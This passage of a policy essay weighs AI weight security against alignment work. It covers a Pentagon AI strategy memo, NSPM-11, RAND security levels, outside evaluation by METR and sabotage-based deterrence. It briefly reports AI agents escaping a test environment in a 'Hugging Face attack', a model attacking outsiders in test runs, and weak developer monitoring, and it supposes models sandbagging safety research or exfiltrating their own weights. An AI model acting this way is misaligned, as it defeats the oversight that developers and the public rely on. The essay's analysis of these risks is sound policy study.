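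The American evidence looks worse at first. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He told senior officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He also wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing. He set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law.

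The strategy alarmed people outside the department. Defense One covered it under the headline *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), and a critic in Inkstick objected that it measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. This objection is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of how much each system helps with military missions. His meaning is also uncertain, because he did not define "imperfect alignment", and the memo otherwise uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for policies that agree with one another. But even if he meant poor coordination between offices, he was telling officials to put speed before careful checking.

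Hegseth's memo did not put security ahead of alignment, though. His list of "blockers" to remove includes testing, certification and authorizations to operate, which are the official approvals that a system is secure enough to use. He gave secure data centers one sentence, promising to work with other agencies on technical standards. A Pentagon that follows this memo will neglect both weight security and alignment, because it will treat the checks on each as obstacles.

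Budgets would show more clearly than slogans whether security work is displacing alignment work, but few figures have been published. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to create a steering committee on advanced AI to write a policy for evaluating such systems and reducing their risks. Basumallik and colleagues observe that Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget, and that it may meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. As of 30 June 2026, they had found no public sign that it existed, though the deadline for setting it up had passed in April. A separate team has until January 2028 to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems. It can skip systems that have fewer than 500 users a year or are still in research, and either group might include some of the most powerful.

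The Pentagon has provided very little funding for work on misalignment. But the administration has not published a budget for weight security, so critics can't show that spending on it took money from misalignment work.

A better example of displacement is the replacement of Biden's NSM-25 with Trump's NSPM-11. Biden's memorandum came with a framework that banned some government uses of AI, marked others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objects that NSPM-11 has no equivalent. The Trump administration kept the offer to help companies resist spies and made it more detailed, but dropped the framework for the government's own use of AI. Still, EPIC's complaint is mainly about rights and privacy, not models with aims of their own. Trump's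 officials might well have dropped the framework even if nobody had proposed guarding weights.

Security institutions can also take up misalignment once they see it as a threat. On 30 September 2026, a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) gave senators METR's account of the Hugging Face attack and of similar risks across the industry. The subcommittee, which also oversees disaster management, seems unlikely to have held a hearing on alignment that wasn't framed as a security problem. But if alignment relies on this route, officials may study only the kinds of misalignment that resemble an attack and overlook others, such as a model that quietly does poor work on safety research.

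### Protecting a lead could speed up the race

Governments grant patents because people invest more in an invention when others can't copy it. Weight security could have the same effect on AI, which would be a drawback to anyone who thinks development is already too fast. A developer that expects to keep what it builds has more reason to build quickly. A rival that can't wait and steal the result has to spend more on its own chips and research. Both could then develop AI faster than they would if the weights were easy to steal.

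Some developers' beliefs about leadership make this worse. Calvin's list of criticisms includes a comment by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this has a reason to use any time it gains to stay first. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that some of the conduct on the list, including this comment, could have been handled better, but he defends the strategy behind it. He argues that a company can raise the whole industry's standards by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that it has far more influence at the frontier. This may be true, but it gives the company no obvious point at which to stop.

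Security would probably make less difference than the patent argument implies, because neither American nor Chinese developers seem to be holding back much because of theft. American developers already plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, even though no outsider can confirm that their weights are safe from a state. Chinese developers are building their own models, with or without help from distillation.

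Poor security also makes it harder to slow down, because a leader that expects a rival to steal its latest model has less reason to use its lead for safety work. Theft could also undermine a verified agreement between countries to slow down, because a third party that had not signed could steal a model from one that had. Security makes restraint possible but gives no one a reason to choose it, so whether it speeds up the race depends on what the leaders want to do with their lead.

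### What secrecy hides from outsiders

Outside researchers who study misalignment need evidence about how models behave, how developers trained them and which safeguards failed. Much of this evidence is also useful to competitors. A company that protects its methods as strictly as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose for the highest security levels will hide much of the evidence from outside researchers too.

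METR ran into this problem in 2026. Its October review contained no redactions, though Anthropic had the right to make them or to veto publication, but the reviewers had seen only the company's own report. Anthropic gave METR far more access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers still have to trust its judgment about evidence they can't see, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

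In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, because trust in a good evaluator is not enough. The science of losing control of AI is young, and companies' claims about it are often too vague to verify. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell which of them were careful and which were friendly to the company. Competitors mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because legal and social obstacles make private sharing difficult. Independent scientists also have less to gain from fast development than company employees do, so they might weigh safety against speed differently.

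Strict security could also silence employees. When a company limits information to those who need it, fewer people can see that a safety test has failed or that managers have ignored the failure. Employees with government clearances may face prosecution if they tell journalists about classified work. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but they can't report dangers that their company keeps them from learning about.

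Defenders of secrecy can point out that evaluators with confidential access have publicly disagreed with the company that granted it. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Collecting transcripts to share with METR also led Anthropic to discover the fourth of its hacking incidents, from January 2026. Its first search had missed those transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

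A developer can also keep a model's weights secret while publishing its test results. Nobody can rebuild a model from a report that it attacked outsiders in 9 of 43 runs. Security and alignment research conflict over training methods, since a researcher who wants to know why a model misbehaves may need the same details that would help a rival train one. Outside researchers therefore lose little when developers guard only the weights, but much more when they also guard algorithmic insights. The case for guarding those insights becomes stronger as weights matter less.

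### Who controls a well-guarded model

If security works, insiders hold model weights that nobody else can get. The draft SL5 standard describes a company that keeps its best model for its own use, and Nevo's plan ends with government-owned sites. Either arrangement would give very few people control of the most capable AI.

RAND concedes that a developer's own government may be the hardest intruder to keep out, because it can pass laws, issue orders and send police. Hegseth's memo shows what an unfriendly government buyer might want. It requires the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days, so that suppliers can't restrict military use of their models beyond what the law already forbids. A company that disagrees can refuse to sell as long as the weights are in its own building, but it would have much less say if they were in a federal one. NSPM-11 left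 out the framework that might have limited how officials use a powerful model.

However, weak security gives the model to whichever intelligence service or criminal group is best at stealing, rather than spreading power evenly. The public gets nothing unless the thief publishes the weights. Some security measures also restrict a developer's own leaders. Two-person approval can stop a chief executive from secretly retraining a model to serve them, and Anthropic explicitly includes its own in the controls it recommends for everyone with access. Such measures could restrict government officials too, if courts and legislators could check that they were followed. No government has yet proposed to run an SL5 site under that kind of oversight, so critics are right to ask about it before anyone builds one.

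### If stability depends on being able to sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that no major power would let a rival build AI far beyond human ability if the rival might use it to dominate everyone else. The threatened state would sabotage the project before it succeeds, starting with covert cyberattacks and attacking data centers if necessary. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. If each power expects the others to interfere, none has much to gain from racing for dominance.

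The paper does support some security. Its separate part on nonproliferation calls for states to keep model weights and advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors. That would take roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, since RAND puts well-funded terrorist groups in the same class as criminal syndicates. SL4 and SL5 are in tension with the paper's case for deterrence, because they are meant to keep out the states whose ability to interfere is supposed to keep the peace. If a state began to build such defences around its best project, a rival might think it was preparing to pull decisively ahead, and could decide to strike before the defences were finished.

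The conflict is only partial, because stealing a model and disabling it take different kinds of access. A data center could block every attempt to copy the weights and still lose its electricity in an attack. Gladstone AI claims that attacks costing less than $20,000 could disable a site, which suggests that sabotage will stay possible for a long time. But perfect secrecy would keep a rival from knowing what is happening inside. The rival would have to judge the project by its chips and power lines, and might attack a harmless project or fail to notice a dangerous one.

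Two critics of the paper, Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy analyst, and Jason Ross Arnold, who wants military-grade protection for the riskiest models, argue that AI progress is already too hard to observe for this kind of deterrence to be reliable. Unlike nuclear tests and missile silos, which are visible from outside, a better training method may leave no trace. States would also have to agree, at least roughly, on what level of progress justifies sabotage, and they have not done so.

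If the critics are right, leaving weights poorly guarded would add little stability. It would also expose them to every other thief. Negotiated inspections could let a rival learn what a project is for without getting the model, and might make strong security look less threatening. But inspectors would need access to the places that SL5 is designed to close, and nobody has yet shown how to give it safely. The objection is therefore best read as a warning against hardening a single national project in secret. It is a much weaker argument against bringing ordinary commercial developers up to SL3.

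### Where the two views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts that could be checked, such as whether developers use the time that security gains them to work on safety. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have described slowing their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, in order to improve safety. This shows that leading companies will sometimes give up speed, but they did so after a series of public incidents, not because better security had given them a comfortable lead. On the other side, Calvin's list includes Anthropic's heavy spending on using AI to speed up its research, with Claude now leading 26 percent of AI development tasks. Amodei describes this as ordinary business that predates his call to "pace the frontier". Neither company appears to publish how it divides its researchers' time or computing power between safety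 and making models more capable, so outsiders can't tell how either would use an extra month.

It is also unclear whether defences hold against a capable insider that is a model. In the Hugging Face attack, agents got past the limits of a test environment, but such environments are usually much weaker than the dedicated enclaves proposed for weights. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so outside study of the problem has begun. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its August report. No developer seems to have published a test in which a frontier model tried to get its own weights out of a system built to SL4 or above, so the claim that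 barriers against spies will also stop models rests on how the barriers work in principle.

The record is mixed on whether outside scrutiny can survive stricter security. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack produced findings in August that were much worse than OpenAI's first announcements had implied, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien are prominent advocates of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but the investigation is public and anyone can compare the accounts. However, the investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) criticises the same dependence on companies in official testing in Britain and the United States, where companies let evaluators in before a release but have no obligation to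 act on what they find. Companies can already keep outsiders away for commercial reasons, and a strict security regime would let them cite security instead, which is a more respectable reason.
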